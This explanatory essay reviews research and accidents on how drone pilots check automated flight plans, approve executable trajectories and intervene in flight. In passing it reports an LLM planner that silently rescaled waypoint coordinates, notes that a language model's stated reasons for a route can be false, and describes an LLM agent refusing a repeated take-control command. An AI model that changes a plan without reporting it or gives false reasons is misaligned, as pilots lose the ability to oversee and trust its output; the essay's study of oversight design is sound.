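At a checkpoint, the pilot has to judge one or more routes from what is on the screen. A useful display helps the pilot accept sound plans and reject faulty ones, while a display that only makes the pilot more confident leads them to accept more of both. To separate these effects, experimenters count correct acceptances (sound plans that people accept) and correct rejections (faulty plans that people reject). Where the pilot can only accept or reject, the correct rejection rate is the catch rate. All the measurements below come from people supervising or planning for simulated unmanned vehicles, and none involved a plan written by a language model.

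### A drone that mistook an object for a person

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations from drones that act on their own during a search. For example, when a drone detects mist, it flies lower and slower, and a label on the map shows what it detected and how it responded. The screen also shows video from each drone.

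The main group was 78 people recruited online who had no drone expertise. Each watched one of five recorded missions, which lasted about 90 seconds and stopped after a drone explained its action. They then answered questions about the conditions, the drone's speed and altitude, and whether its action was justified. When a drone correctly reported mist, participants perceived 62.5% of the mission status correctly. When a drone mistook an object for a person and started tracking it, they perceived only 23% correctly. Seven people with drone experience watched all five missions, and five of them also believed the object was a person.

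Most of the online participants who saw the false detection understood the explanation (87.5% knew what the drone was doing), and 81% looked at the video or said they wanted to. The video contained evidence against the detection, but people couldn't make it out well enough to use it. Ten of the study's 15 comments about the difficulty of recognising objects in the video were about this mission.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their design can't show this, because every mission came with an explanation. The two missions also differed in scenario as well as in the drone's accuracy, since one involved mist and the other a supposed person. Only about 16 online participants saw each mission. The 23% is the share of questions answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how many errors participants caught. Participants watched recordings, so they couldn't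 send the drone back for a closer look.

The study also compared short and detailed explanations in two missions where one drone correctly found a person while another falsely reported mist. With short labels, 64% of participants understood both drones' events and actions, compared with 48% with detailed boxes. The 48% figure is doubtful because the paper also states that only 25% of participants with detailed boxes noticed the drone switch to tracking. Median workload was almost the same, at 86 and 84.5 out of 100. Short labels may help people follow several drones at once, but only two of the seven experts noticed the false mist report in the mission with short labels.

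### Explanations that helped people reject bad plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports a more encouraging result from a different kind of experiment. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended Plan A for each mission and offered Plan B as its second choice. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which participants received in messages.

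Each participant used three versions of the display. The first showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in text and a diagram. The third also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara (2017) reviews the results in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

| Display | Correct acceptances | Correct rejections |
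|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The first row is calculated from the increases Bhaskara reports, assuming they are percentage points. Neither response time nor workload differed between the three displays.

Correct acceptances and correct rejections both rose, so the display helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Since three in eight recommendations were wrong, these rates mean that about 26% of the recommendations people accepted were wrong when they saw the plans alone, and about 11% when they saw the full display. The statement of uncertainty helped mainly with bad plans, adding 14 percentage points to correct rejections and two to correct acceptances.

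The task was easier than most route reviews in one respect, because participants who rejected Plan A could choose a finished Plan B, which was the right answer in those missions. A drone pilot who rejects the only route on the screen may have to delay the flight.

### Later experiments are less consistent

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) repeated the test with 131 students, who each chose between two vehicles in 200 missions. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed which environmental factors the software had considered and how they affected each vehicle. With this information, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. A later paper, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, reports an effect on accuracy of d = 0.43 in the group's earlier studies, conventionally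 considered small to medium.

The gain doesn't always include catching more errors. In two earlier experiments that the 2024 paper describes, people were better at telling good advice from bad, mostly because they accepted more of the good advice. They also became more inclined to agree in general. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, a more detailed display lowered the correct rejection rate.

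In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could pay a small amount to check the advice with a calculator. Those with the more detailed display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saves time, but for a pilot it is a benefit only if the display is as good as the check it replaces. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload was also higher.

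In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people examined the details more carefully when the software withheld its recommendation. However, the added details improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with them. This complicates the case for delaying the computer's route, which is that an early recommendation can narrow what pilots look at.

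### Evidence or justification

These results may differ because people had evidence independent of the machine's judgement in only some of the studies. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the messages supplied that evidence. A participant who knew what the commander wanted could read the agent's reasons and notice that they didn't account for it. The reasons were always accurate, and they were useful because they showed what the agent had left out.

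In the swarm study, the drone reported a person because its image software had wrongly detected one. The explanation repeated that error, and a fuller one would have done the same. The video provided independent evidence but was hard to interpret. Participants in Loft and colleagues' study had a usable independent check, the calculator, but the display led them to use it less.

A planner's stated reasons can help a drone pilot catch some errors but not others. If the reasons are "shortest route, clear of closed airspace", a pilot who knows about a new crane can see that the planner hasn't accounted for it. But if the planner has the wrong position for the airspace boundary, the same sentence reassures the pilot without revealing the error. To catch it, the pilot needs to see the boundary on the map, preferably from a current official source.

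This explanation is an inference, because none of these experiments varied only the independence of the evidence, and it doesn't easily account for the lower correct rejection rate in the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. How often the machine errs may also matter. In a study described in the 2024 paper, Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the advice would be. More explanation helped participants reject bad advice when reliability was low, but it didn't eliminate their tendency to accept bad advice when reliability was high. A flight planner in daily use should be far more reliable than one that errs in a quarter or more of missions, so its pilots may read the reasons less carefully than these participants did.

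### NASA's preflight risk displays

NASA's studies are closer to a drone pilot's daily work. In *Developing and testing two interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider (SDSP) tools*, Feldman, Martin and colleagues compared two screens that show predicted hazards along a route before take-off. The hazards include low battery, nearby buildings and trees, people on the ground, poor satellite positioning and radio interference. One screen is a dashboard that lists the alerts for every drone in a single table. The other shows the hazards for one drone at a time, and the user can drag its route on the map and have the software reassess it.

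The 16 participants were eight human-factors specialists and eight people with drone-flying experience. After training, each used both screens, one for a wildlife survey and the other for package deliveries, with four simulated drones in each scenario. They first answered simple questions, such as which drones had a population alert, then harder ones about which risks to fix and how. A second paper by Feldman, Martin and colleagues, *Usability of pre-flight planning interfaces for Supplemental Data Service Provider tools*, reports the response times and workload.

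| Measure | Dashboard | Map with one drone at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions answered correctly | 91% | 93% |
| Time to count all hazards | 13.9 s | 25.3 s |
| Time to count one type of hazard | 4.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Workload for battery and rerouting tasks (0–100) | 36.1 | 38.4 |
| Workload for population hazard tasks (0–100) | 33.3 | 40.5 |

The differences in workload were not statistically significant. The times differed significantly, but they include only people who answered correctly on both screens (nine for the first question and 11 for the second). Counting every hazard took at least six clicks on the map screen and none on the dashboard. The map screen also ran over a remote connection with a noticeable lag, and a technical fault made some participants count a different type of hazard on it. The layout probably explains much, but not necessarily all, of the difference in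 times.

The dashboard was fast, but clicking on an alert turned it from red or yellow to blue, and some participants then left it out of their count. Yellow also meant an acceptable route close to a limit on the map screen, while on the dashboard it meant that the route had passed the limit and needed replanning.

A more serious problem appeared in the harder tasks, where participants often fixed one hazard without considering another. In the wildlife scenario, all eight people with the map screen noticed that a route passed over people fishing by a creek. Six moved a waypoint north to avoid the creek, and the other two shortened the route or removed waypoints. The population alert disappeared, but the drone still had an unacceptable low-battery alert, which a longer route would make worse. Only two of the eight said they had considered the battery, although the screen updated the battery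 figure after every change. Participants also complained that fixing one hazard could create another, and some dragged the route around at random until the alerts cleared.

These studies don't measure how well pilots catch planning errors, because the software had already found the hazards and the researchers' questions directed people towards them. The 91% and 93% figures show that people could read the screens, but not whether anyone would have noticed a hazard the software missed or doubted a false alert.

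### One route review

These findings can guide the design of a single review screen. Suppose a planner reroutes a drone that films foxes around people by a creek. The screen could show the pilot five items, with figures invented for this example.

| Item | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|
| Margins | Lands with 17% battery (minimum 15%). Passes 80 m from people (minimum 50 m) |
| Data age | Wind forecast is 3 hours old. A headwind 2 m/s stronger would use up the battery margin |
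| Changes since the last version | Waypoint 8 moved 120 m north. Battery on landing fell from 26% to 17% |
| Rejected alternative | South of the creek: lands with 24% battery, but passes 20 m from trees (minimum 30 m) |
| Planner's reason | "Moved north to avoid people at the creek", with a link to the population map |

The two NASA screens give a reason to show margins as numbers. The battery limit was 15% on one and 25% on the other, so a route that ended with 20% would pass on the first and fail on the second. A pilot who sees "20%, minimum 15%" can judge whether 15% is enough in that day's wind, but can't judge that from a colour alone. No known experiment has compared margins with pass or fail marks. A margin can also mislead if the calculation behind it is wrong. For example, NeLV's published range limit would show distance to spare on some legs that need more fuel than the aircraft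 can carry. The screen should therefore show what the figure includes, such as take-off, landing and wind.

Some of NASA's participants asked to see how old the data was, but an experiment by Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, suggests that showing the age alone can do harm. Participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When the display also showed that the report was an hour old, this benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail made the situation more ambiguous, perhaps because people couldn't tell what an hour meant for the fog. The example therefore gives the consequence of an old forecast as well as its age, but nobody has tested whether this wording avoids the problem.

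In both the convoy and writing experiments, people's preferences were a poor guide to what worked. In the convoy experiment, the version that showed only reasons led to the fewest wrong acceptances, but participants rated it lowest for usability and trust.

The creek case supports showing pilots what has changed since the last version. Six people moved the route, and most didn't think about the battery even though the new figure was on the screen. Putting the old and new battery figures side by side could plausibly make the detour's extra battery use harder to overlook, but this hasn't been tested. A pilot who looks only at the changes could also miss a wrong destination that has been there since the first version, so the whole route should stay visible beside the list of changes.

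One of NASA's participants said it would help if the map screen suggested a few routes to choose from. The experiments with Plan A and Plan B don't show how much an alternative helps, because participants had both plans at every level of explanation. In the fox example, the alternative is useful because it comes with the reason it was rejected. A pilot who knows that the landowner felled those trees last month can correct the map and have the software plan again. Without the reason, the pilot wouldn't know to mention the trees.

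The planner's stated reason should have the lowest priority for screen space. The reasons that helped in Mercado and colleagues' experiment were always accurate, but a language model's reasons can be false, like the claim of a clear path in the FRAMe example. A reason is safer when it links to something the pilot can check, such as the population map. The map should also show where its information came from, because it won't help the pilot catch an error if it relies on the same faulty detection as the reason.

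An exact record of what the model did is more useful to the pilot than the model's explanation of why. *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan) describes a system whose operator can open the prompts and outputs behind each decision. If the operator types that the yellow drone should come home and the blue one should take over waypoints 25 to 28, the output contains the commands the software will run, so the operator can check that the model chose the right drones and waypoints. Reading the record takes time and some technical knowledge, and the paper reports no measurement of whether it helps people catch errors.

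Their flight tests also show that a stated reason can give an operator little information. In the second flight, the agent in charge of the mission refused to take control after take-off and reported that safety conditions were unmet. The operator kept repeating the command. Later analysis pointed to a possible discrepancy in the reported altitude. Displaying the altitude reading next to the required value would have given the operator something to investigate.

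A confidence label is a poor substitute for any of these items. In the 2024 experiment, some participants saw advice labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so the labels brought no overall gain. In an earlier study the paper describes, many pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft disagreed with the software whenever its confidence was low. A drone pilot who sees "72% confident" on a route would have the same problem, whereas one who sees "the wind over the ridge is uncertain" at least knows what to look up.

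Five items may be too many for a pilot in a hurry. Participants in the swarm study correctly reported about four details on average, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend showing no more than four. The study used short videos of moving drones, so the limit may not apply to a pilot who can reread a still screen before take-off. For an urgent flight, the designer could open the review with the margins and the changes next to the map, and put the rejected alternative and the planner's reason one click away. A forecast old enough to threaten a margin should stay in view, because a pilot who doesn't know about it has no reason to click.

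## Approving the executable flight and later changes to it

A pilot can review a path carefully and still approve a faulty flight, because the autopilot also needs instructions that the path doesn't contain, and these can be wrong even if every waypoint is right. Before take-off, software has to add speeds, turns, take-off and landing patterns, commands such as starting a camera, and fallback plans for problems such as a lost radio link.

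### What changes when a path becomes a trajectory

A fixed-wing aircraft can't change direction on the spot. In still air, the radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g · tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ is the angle at which the aircraft banks. At the ULTRA's cruising speed of 40 metres per second and a bank of, say, 30 degrees, the radius is about 280 metres.

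Suppose a path heads straight for closed airspace and turns 90 degrees at a waypoint 200 metres before the boundary. On the map, the path stays clear. But if the autopilot flies over the waypoint before it starts to turn, the aircraft travels about 280 metres past the waypoint, which takes it about 80 metres into the closed airspace. If the autopilot starts the turn early, the aircraft stays clear. The waypoints are the same in both cases, and only an autopilot setting differs.

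A number's meaning can also change during conversion. "120 metres" could mean 120 metres above the ground, above the take-off point or above sea level. At an airfield 180 metres above sea level, a target 120 metres above sea level would be 60 metres below the runway. A similar confusion contributed to an airline accident near Strasbourg in January 1992. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how the crew of an Airbus A320 tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and interpreted the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

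A pilot who has approved only the path cannot catch such errors. In the *UAV-SwarmAgent* prototype, a model silently rescaled waypoint coordinates. A pilot would not have caught this by approving the path either, because the change came afterwards.

### A taxi speed of 155 knots

On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone, landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California and stopped. It then accelerated and left the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reported $5.3 million in damage, including damage to the sensors.

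The mission plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots (287 km/h) at that waypoint. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to a bug in the automated planning software. *Air Force: Software Glitch Caused Global Hawk UAV Mishap* (Liang, 2000) reports the same cause from the Air Force's own investigation. The aircraft had come back early because of a temperature problem in its electronics compartment and was following a fallback plan. The crew didn't know about the taxi speed stored in that plan, and the aircraft used it when the command to start taxiing went out.

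Williams quotes the accident board as saying that planners took three to five weeks to write and validate a mission once the targets were final, and the schedule set aside ten days for validation. But the team had not validated the taxi commands for this particular fallback, which made the aircraft accelerate and turn right as it would after take-off. The accident is therefore evidence of a gap in what people checked, but it doesn't show that a reviewer looked at "155 knots" and accepted it.

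A simple speed limit might not have caught the error either, because 155 knots is far too fast for taxiing but well below the Global Hawk's cruising speed of 345 knots. A validator needs separate limits for taxiing, take-off, flight and landing, and it has to apply them to every fallback plan. Williams recommends that anyone who commands an aircraft to taxi should have information about the intended speed. A button labelled "Taxi at 155 knots" would have given the crew a chance to notice the error before sending the command.

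### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Even when a pilot gets that chance, they may not notice the fault. The closest experiment used airline automation without a language model. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. The automation proposed to carry out each clearance, and the pilot could allow or refuse it. Each descent contained a different conflict.

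Some conflicts were in the clearance itself, so even perfect execution would have been wrong, while others arose because the automation implemented a sound clearance badly. Olson and Sarter (1999) divide these two groups further in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, a paper on the study's design. The drone examples below are invented.

| Conflict | Drone example |
|---|---|
| The instruction clashes with a rule or another limit | The pilot asks for a shortcut through a zone that needs permission |
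| The instruction is impossible | The pilot asks a drone at 80 metres to "descend" to 100 |
| The automation does less than expected | A speed limit for the whole survey applies only to its first leg |
| The automation does more than expected | A new landing site also deletes the altitude limits on the way there |
| The automation does the task in an unwanted way | The drone loses height by circling over houses |

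Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. Conflicts in the implementation were harder to detect than conflicts in the clearance, and pilots were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

Changing the landing runway on a 757 has this kind of side effect. The flight management computer, which stores the route, also deletes the altitude limits for the approach. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the pilot only switches to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. Olson writes that pilots often don't check for the deletion and so violate an altitude limit.

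Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot who has changed the runway checks whether the new one appears, so a failed change is easy to see. The deleted altitudes are elsewhere, where the pilot has no reason to look.

### What made detection harder

In a later summary of the research, Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page with the information needed to detect an error still missed it. He blames a cluttered layout with many similar-looking numbers. The miss rate among all pilots would be higher if some never opened the page. For example, if only half opened it, about 62% of all pilots would miss the error, counting the half who didn't look and nearly a quarter of those who did.

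The experiment also compared text with graphic displays. Drawing on wider research on displays, Olson recommends graphics when a pilot must combine several numbers, such as when judging a descent. For a drone, a side view of the trajectory above the terrain would let the pilot see a dip towards a hill without comparing two columns of altitudes. The pilot should still have access to the exact figures, since a graph may hide an error of a few metres.

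When the software loaded digital clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots were less likely to notice one of the impossible instructions, to "descend" to an altitude above them. They also knew less about their current altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, their response was late or misdirected, and some tried to diagnose an autopilot fault that didn't exist. LLM-assisted planners also fill in values for the pilot. Making pilots retype every altitude would keep them involved but introduce typing errors, so showing the current and new values together, as in "80 m → 100 m (climb)", might work better.

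Neither experience nor distrust of the automation reliably helped pilots catch its mistakes. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect them. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) suggests that these pilots had forgotten some of their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. He also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. Pilots can distrust automation in general without knowing which settings to check.

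These pilots were flying an aircraft during a descent, while a drone pilot can often read the trajectory before take-off without time pressure, which should make errors easier to detect. But a drone pilot who typed one sentence has entered far less of the plan than a 757 pilot who sets up an approach, and so may have fewer expectations to check it against. The effects probably run in the same direction for drones but may differ in size.

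### Pilots like to be asked

In *Management by consent*, pilots could refuse but often failed to. Yet *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots by the same researchers, found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception and full automation. They most often cited control as the reason.

This preference is a good reason to ask for pilots' consent, since pilots who feel shut out may resist a system or work around it. It isn't evidence that they detect errors, because it comes from a survey of what pilots wanted and not from the experiment in which they faced actual faults. A pilot who approves a faulty change and lands safely may never hear about the fault, so even long experience with consent can leave pilots overconfident. Still, 78.2% of the surveyed pilots said automation had surprised them at some point, so most knew it could behave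 unexpectedly.

The survey also found that pilots leaned towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. In the experiment, time pressure was one of the conditions under which pilots missed more conflicts. Switching to management by exception wouldn't solve this, because the pilot would still have to notice the fault.

Refusing a change may also be easier than correcting it. Olson cites another survey in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. An approval screen therefore needs to let pilots easily change a speed or an altitude and see what else the change affects.

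### When the pilot introduces the error

A pilot's own correction can be as dangerous as a fault in the planner. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach and had to reprogram the route quickly. Air traffic control had cleared them to fly to a point called Rozo. The crew entered "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles in the wrong direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way around while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to notice, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

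The computer followed the crew's command, which would have passed a format check. A comparison with the previous route would have shown a turn of nearly 180 degrees away from the destination. Drone software can make the same comparison whenever a pilot types a place name or drags a waypoint. If the new leg points away from the landing site, the software can prompt the pilot to confirm the place on a map.

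The runway case calls for a different display. After any edit, the software should separate what the pilot changed from what changed as a result:

- Changed by you: landing runway.
- Also changed: three altitude limits deleted.

The second line matters more because the pilot already knows about the first. If a list mixed the two, the pilot could miss the deletion among the expected changes.

### How to tie an approval to one version

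The following procedure is a design proposal based on these failures. No known trial has tested it with drone pilots.

1. The software creates the exact file that the autopilot will receive. It reads the waypoints back out of that file and compares them with the approved path. Everything else appears in a list of additions, with the reason for each, such as "circle added to lose 200 metres of height". An addition without a reason blocks approval.

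2. The validator checks the file against the limits for each phase of flight. It checks the fallback plans in the same way as the main one.

3. A simulator flies the file with the same autopilot settings as the real aircraft. *AeroEval*'s simulations of LLM-written missions found errors that code checks missed, but here the simulation also has to cover the fallbacks. A mission with 12 legs and three possible emergencies needs at least 36 extra runs, one for each emergency on each leg. The pilot needs to look only at the runs that end badly or somewhere unexpected.

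4. The pilot reviews the trajectory and approves it. The software then stores a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one digit of one altitude produces a different code. The approval record also includes the aircraft's identity, its autopilot settings, the dates of the map and weather data, and the latest permitted take-off time.

5. Before take-off, the software checks that the fingerprint still matches. It also downloads the mission from the aircraft and compares it with the approved one, since a fault can occur during the upload. Autopilots may round coordinates slightly when they store them, so this last comparison needs a small tolerance, perhaps a few centimetres.

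6. Any edit cancels the approval, including an edit by the pilot. The software creates a new file and repeats every check. The pilot then reviews the changes beside the complete trajectory and approves the new version.

The record should identify the aircraft because a command that is right for one aircraft can destroy another. Williams describes an accident with the Shadow, a small US Army drone. After the automatic landing system failed and one Shadow was damaged, its crew sent a command to stop the engine. The damaged antenna didn't receive the command, and the ground station's software kept it waiting. The station then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, and the software sent it the old command. The second Shadow's engine stopped and it crashed. The crew had skipped checklist items before the handover, and their screen didn't clearly show that the command was still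 waiting. Software that ties each command to one aircraft would not have sent it to the second.

Autopilot settings belong there too, because the same file can produce different flights under different settings, as in the turning example. Williams also reports that the autopilot of the Predator, another military drone, didn't fully account for what the aircraft could do and sometimes commanded extreme manoeuvres. A simulator that moves a dot smoothly along the path would not show these manoeuvres.

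A fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since the pilot approved it. The Global Hawk's plan could have had a valid fingerprint and still contained the 155-knot taxi speed. The fingerprint prevents the aircraft from flying a different plan from the one the pilot approved.

A second approver may help less than expected. According to Olson, a second crew member catches relatively few errors in airline cockpits because both people understand the situation in much the same way. A second reviewer of a drone flight would be more useful if they had different information from the first. For example, one person could compare the trajectory with the original request while the other compares it with current airspace notices.

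### One waypoint, 104 seconds

Rerunning every check is useful even when the pilot has moved only one waypoint. In this invented example, if only the edited part of the path were checked, a flight that breaks an airspace rule would be approved.

An ULTRA has to fly 10 km due east from A to C, with waypoint B halfway. After C, it crosses controlled airspace, where its clearance ends at 14:00. Under the approved plan, it leaves this airspace at 13:58:30, with 90 seconds to spare. Shortly before take-off, the pilot sees a shower near B and drags the waypoint 5 km north.

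Each of the two edited legs is now √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07 km long. The distance from A to C rises to 14.14 km, and at 40 metres per second the extra 4.14 km takes about 104 seconds. These figures leave out wind and the shape of the turns.

| Check | Approved plan | After moving B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed airspace on the edited legs | None | None |
| Fuel from A to C | 0.9 litres | 1.3 litres |
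| Time of leaving the controlled zone | 13:58:30 | 14:00:14 |
| End of clearance | 14:00:00 | 14:00:00 |

Both edited legs are clear, and the extra fuel is trivial. The violation is on a leg the pilot didn't edit, in a zone that passed its check a few minutes earlier. The pilot has little reason to look there, just as the 757 pilots had little reason to look at the deleted altitudes. The software should therefore display the consequence: "Moving B makes the aircraft leave the controlled zone 14 seconds after its clearance ends."

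The pilot could ask air traffic control for a later limit or take off a minute earlier, which would leave a margin of 46 seconds. Either choice changes the flight, so the software must rerun the checks before the pilot approves it. For instance, an earlier take-off might put the aircraft over the runway while another is landing.

The original plan can also become invalid without any edit. If the pilot launches two minutes late, the aircraft will leave the zone at 14:00:30. Approval of the plan should therefore expire 90 seconds after the planned take-off time, or sooner if the pilot wants a margin for a headwind.

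## Intervening while the aircraft is flying

After take-off, the pilot can still stop or redirect the aircraft if enough time and distance remain. An override can turn a drone back from a wrong destination 20 km away, but it can't restore fuel already burned or move a flight area set up too close to a crowd.

In December 2024, a pilot lost control of 43 drones at a holiday show in Orlando where the crowd was too close, and one drone severely injured a seven-year-old boy. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the flight area was 59 feet (18 metres) out of position, which brought it closer to the spectators. The pilot had also not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary the drones should stay inside. He let the show continue and told investigators that intervening could have created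 more hazards. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute. The pilot later said that another five to ten minutes with his checklist before the show might have made the difference.

### Fifteen seconds at 40 metres per second

This time budget shows how far ahead a pilot has to spot a problem when NeLV's fixed-wing aircraft, the ULTRA, is flying at 40 metres per second. The times are assumptions for a pilot who is already watching the screen.

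| Step | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 6 s | 240 m |
| Decide and enter a command | 6 s | 240 m |
| Transmit the command and start the manoeuvre | 3 s | 120 m |
| Total | 15 s | 600 m |

After the first 15 seconds, in which it covers about 600 metres, the aircraft needs about another 280 metres to turn away from a boundary straight ahead, which is its turning radius at a bank of 30 degrees. The pilot therefore has to begin intervening at least 880 metres from closed airspace. Avoiding a crane takes less room. Passing 50 metres to one side of it requires about 160 metres of forward distance after the first 600, or 760 metres in total. A tailwind of 10 metres per second adds 150 metres in the first 15 seconds and more during the turn.

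A small multirotor at 10 metres per second covers only 150 metres in the same time, and it can stop in the air.

A pilot can't tell how long they have to act from a hazard's distance on a map alone. If closed airspace begins 2 km ahead, the ULTRA has to start turning after 1,720 metres, which it reaches in 43 seconds. Transmission takes three seconds, so the pilot has 40 seconds to send the command. Software could display that countdown, and it should also subtract the age of the position data, because a position that is five seconds old puts the aircraft 200 metres behind where it is.

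### Hold, return, edit, land or take control

Each action the pilot can take has its own dangers.

| Action | What it can correct | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | A problem the pilot needs time to understand | The battery is low, or a fixed-wing aircraft lacks a clear circle (about 560 m across for the ULTRA) |
| Return to base | A wrong destination or a failed camera | The way back crosses a hill or closed airspace, or has a headwind that the battery can't cover |
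| Edit a waypoint | One bad leg | The hazard is too close, or the detour breaks a fuel or clearance limit later on |
| Land at once | A failing battery or motor | There are people, wires or water below, or a fixed-wing aircraft has no runway |
| Take manual control | A navigation fault | The pilot can't see the aircraft, the video lags, or the pilot is out of practice |

Holding is a good default for a multirotor with plenty of battery, because it gives the pilot time to choose among the other options. It can be the most dangerous choice for a fixed-wing aircraft close to terrain.

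Landing is hard to make safe even when it is automated. In February 2025, Amazon tested its MK30 delivery drone's contingency landing in Pendleton, Oregon. Staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 collided with terrain or an object and was substantially damaged.

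Some faults leave a remote pilot no time to intervene. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 dropped a package in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and struck a thin fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. It lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* recounts that the customer, Jim Brennan, told a local television station he had realised the drone was under a wire and would come up into it. He had no way to stop it. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, an executive whose company helps coordinate drone traffic says that a pilot monitors these flights and that some low-altitude locations are poorly mapped. He suggests better detection on the aircraft itself, which avoids the delay of sending a message to the ground and back.

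### If the data link fails

All five actions need a working data link between the pilot and the aircraft. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a preset fallback, such as continuing, holding, returning or landing. If the autopilot waits ten seconds before treating the link as lost, the ULTRA flies another 400 metres on its old instructions, and the pilot can only warn air traffic control or people near the landing site.

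The fallback can also undo an override that has already worked. Suppose a pilot sends a drone around a helicopter that is dropping water on a fire. A minute later the link fails, and the fallback takes the drone straight home through the helicopter's path. Software should recalculate the fallback after every in-flight change and show it to the pilot, for example as "If the link fails now, the drone will return by the eastern side".

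A partial link failure is more confusing than a complete one, because if the aircraft receives a command but its confirmation doesn't reach the pilot, the pilot may send the command again or try something else. The screen should distinguish "sent" from "confirmed", and an unconfirmed command should expire so that it can't take effect minutes later when the situation has changed.

### One pilot, four drones and a wildfire

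A time budget is useful only if the pilot notices a problem, which is harder with several aircraft. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, reports a NASA simulation in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with a software assistant and two without.

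In one kind of mission, a single drone's battery drained unusually fast. In the other, a change in the weather reduced visibility for all four drones. The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent chat messages when the score changed, and recommended an action once the score reached 50. Without the assistant, the pilots had the same maps and battery data and could take the same actions, but they had to notice the problem themselves.

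| Result | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to first action, battery | 77.5 s (2 pilots) | 43.0 s (5 pilots) |
| Average time to first action, weather | 66.8 s (5 pilots) | 33.5 s (10 pilots) |

The abstract reports no significant difference in objective performance between the two modes. That seems inconsistent with the first row, where eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant and none acted on it only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.8% by an exact test for paired results, and about 6% for the weather split. Dulchinos and colleagues designed the study to explore methods rather than to test hypotheses, and they don't report a test of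 these counts.

The pilots rated their workload as low in both modes, so overload doesn't explain the misses. They also rated their situational awareness about the same with the assistant (27.25 out of 46) as without it (27.40), so pilots can miss a failing battery and still feel well informed.

The researchers scripted the assistant's messages to match the faults, so it never missed one or recommended the wrong action. All but one of the pilots followed its recommendations, and the exception acted before the recommendation arrived. Half of the pilots carried out an action without previewing it. The results show that a correct alert helps a great deal, but not whether pilots would reject a bad recommendation or notice a fault while the assistant reported low risk.

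The response times also suggest that 15 seconds is optimistic. The ULTRA would fly 1.7 km in 43 seconds and 3.1 km in 77.5 seconds. The pilots might have reacted faster to an obstacle than to a draining battery, but a builder who assumes that someone supervising four aircraft will respond in 15 seconds needs evidence for it.

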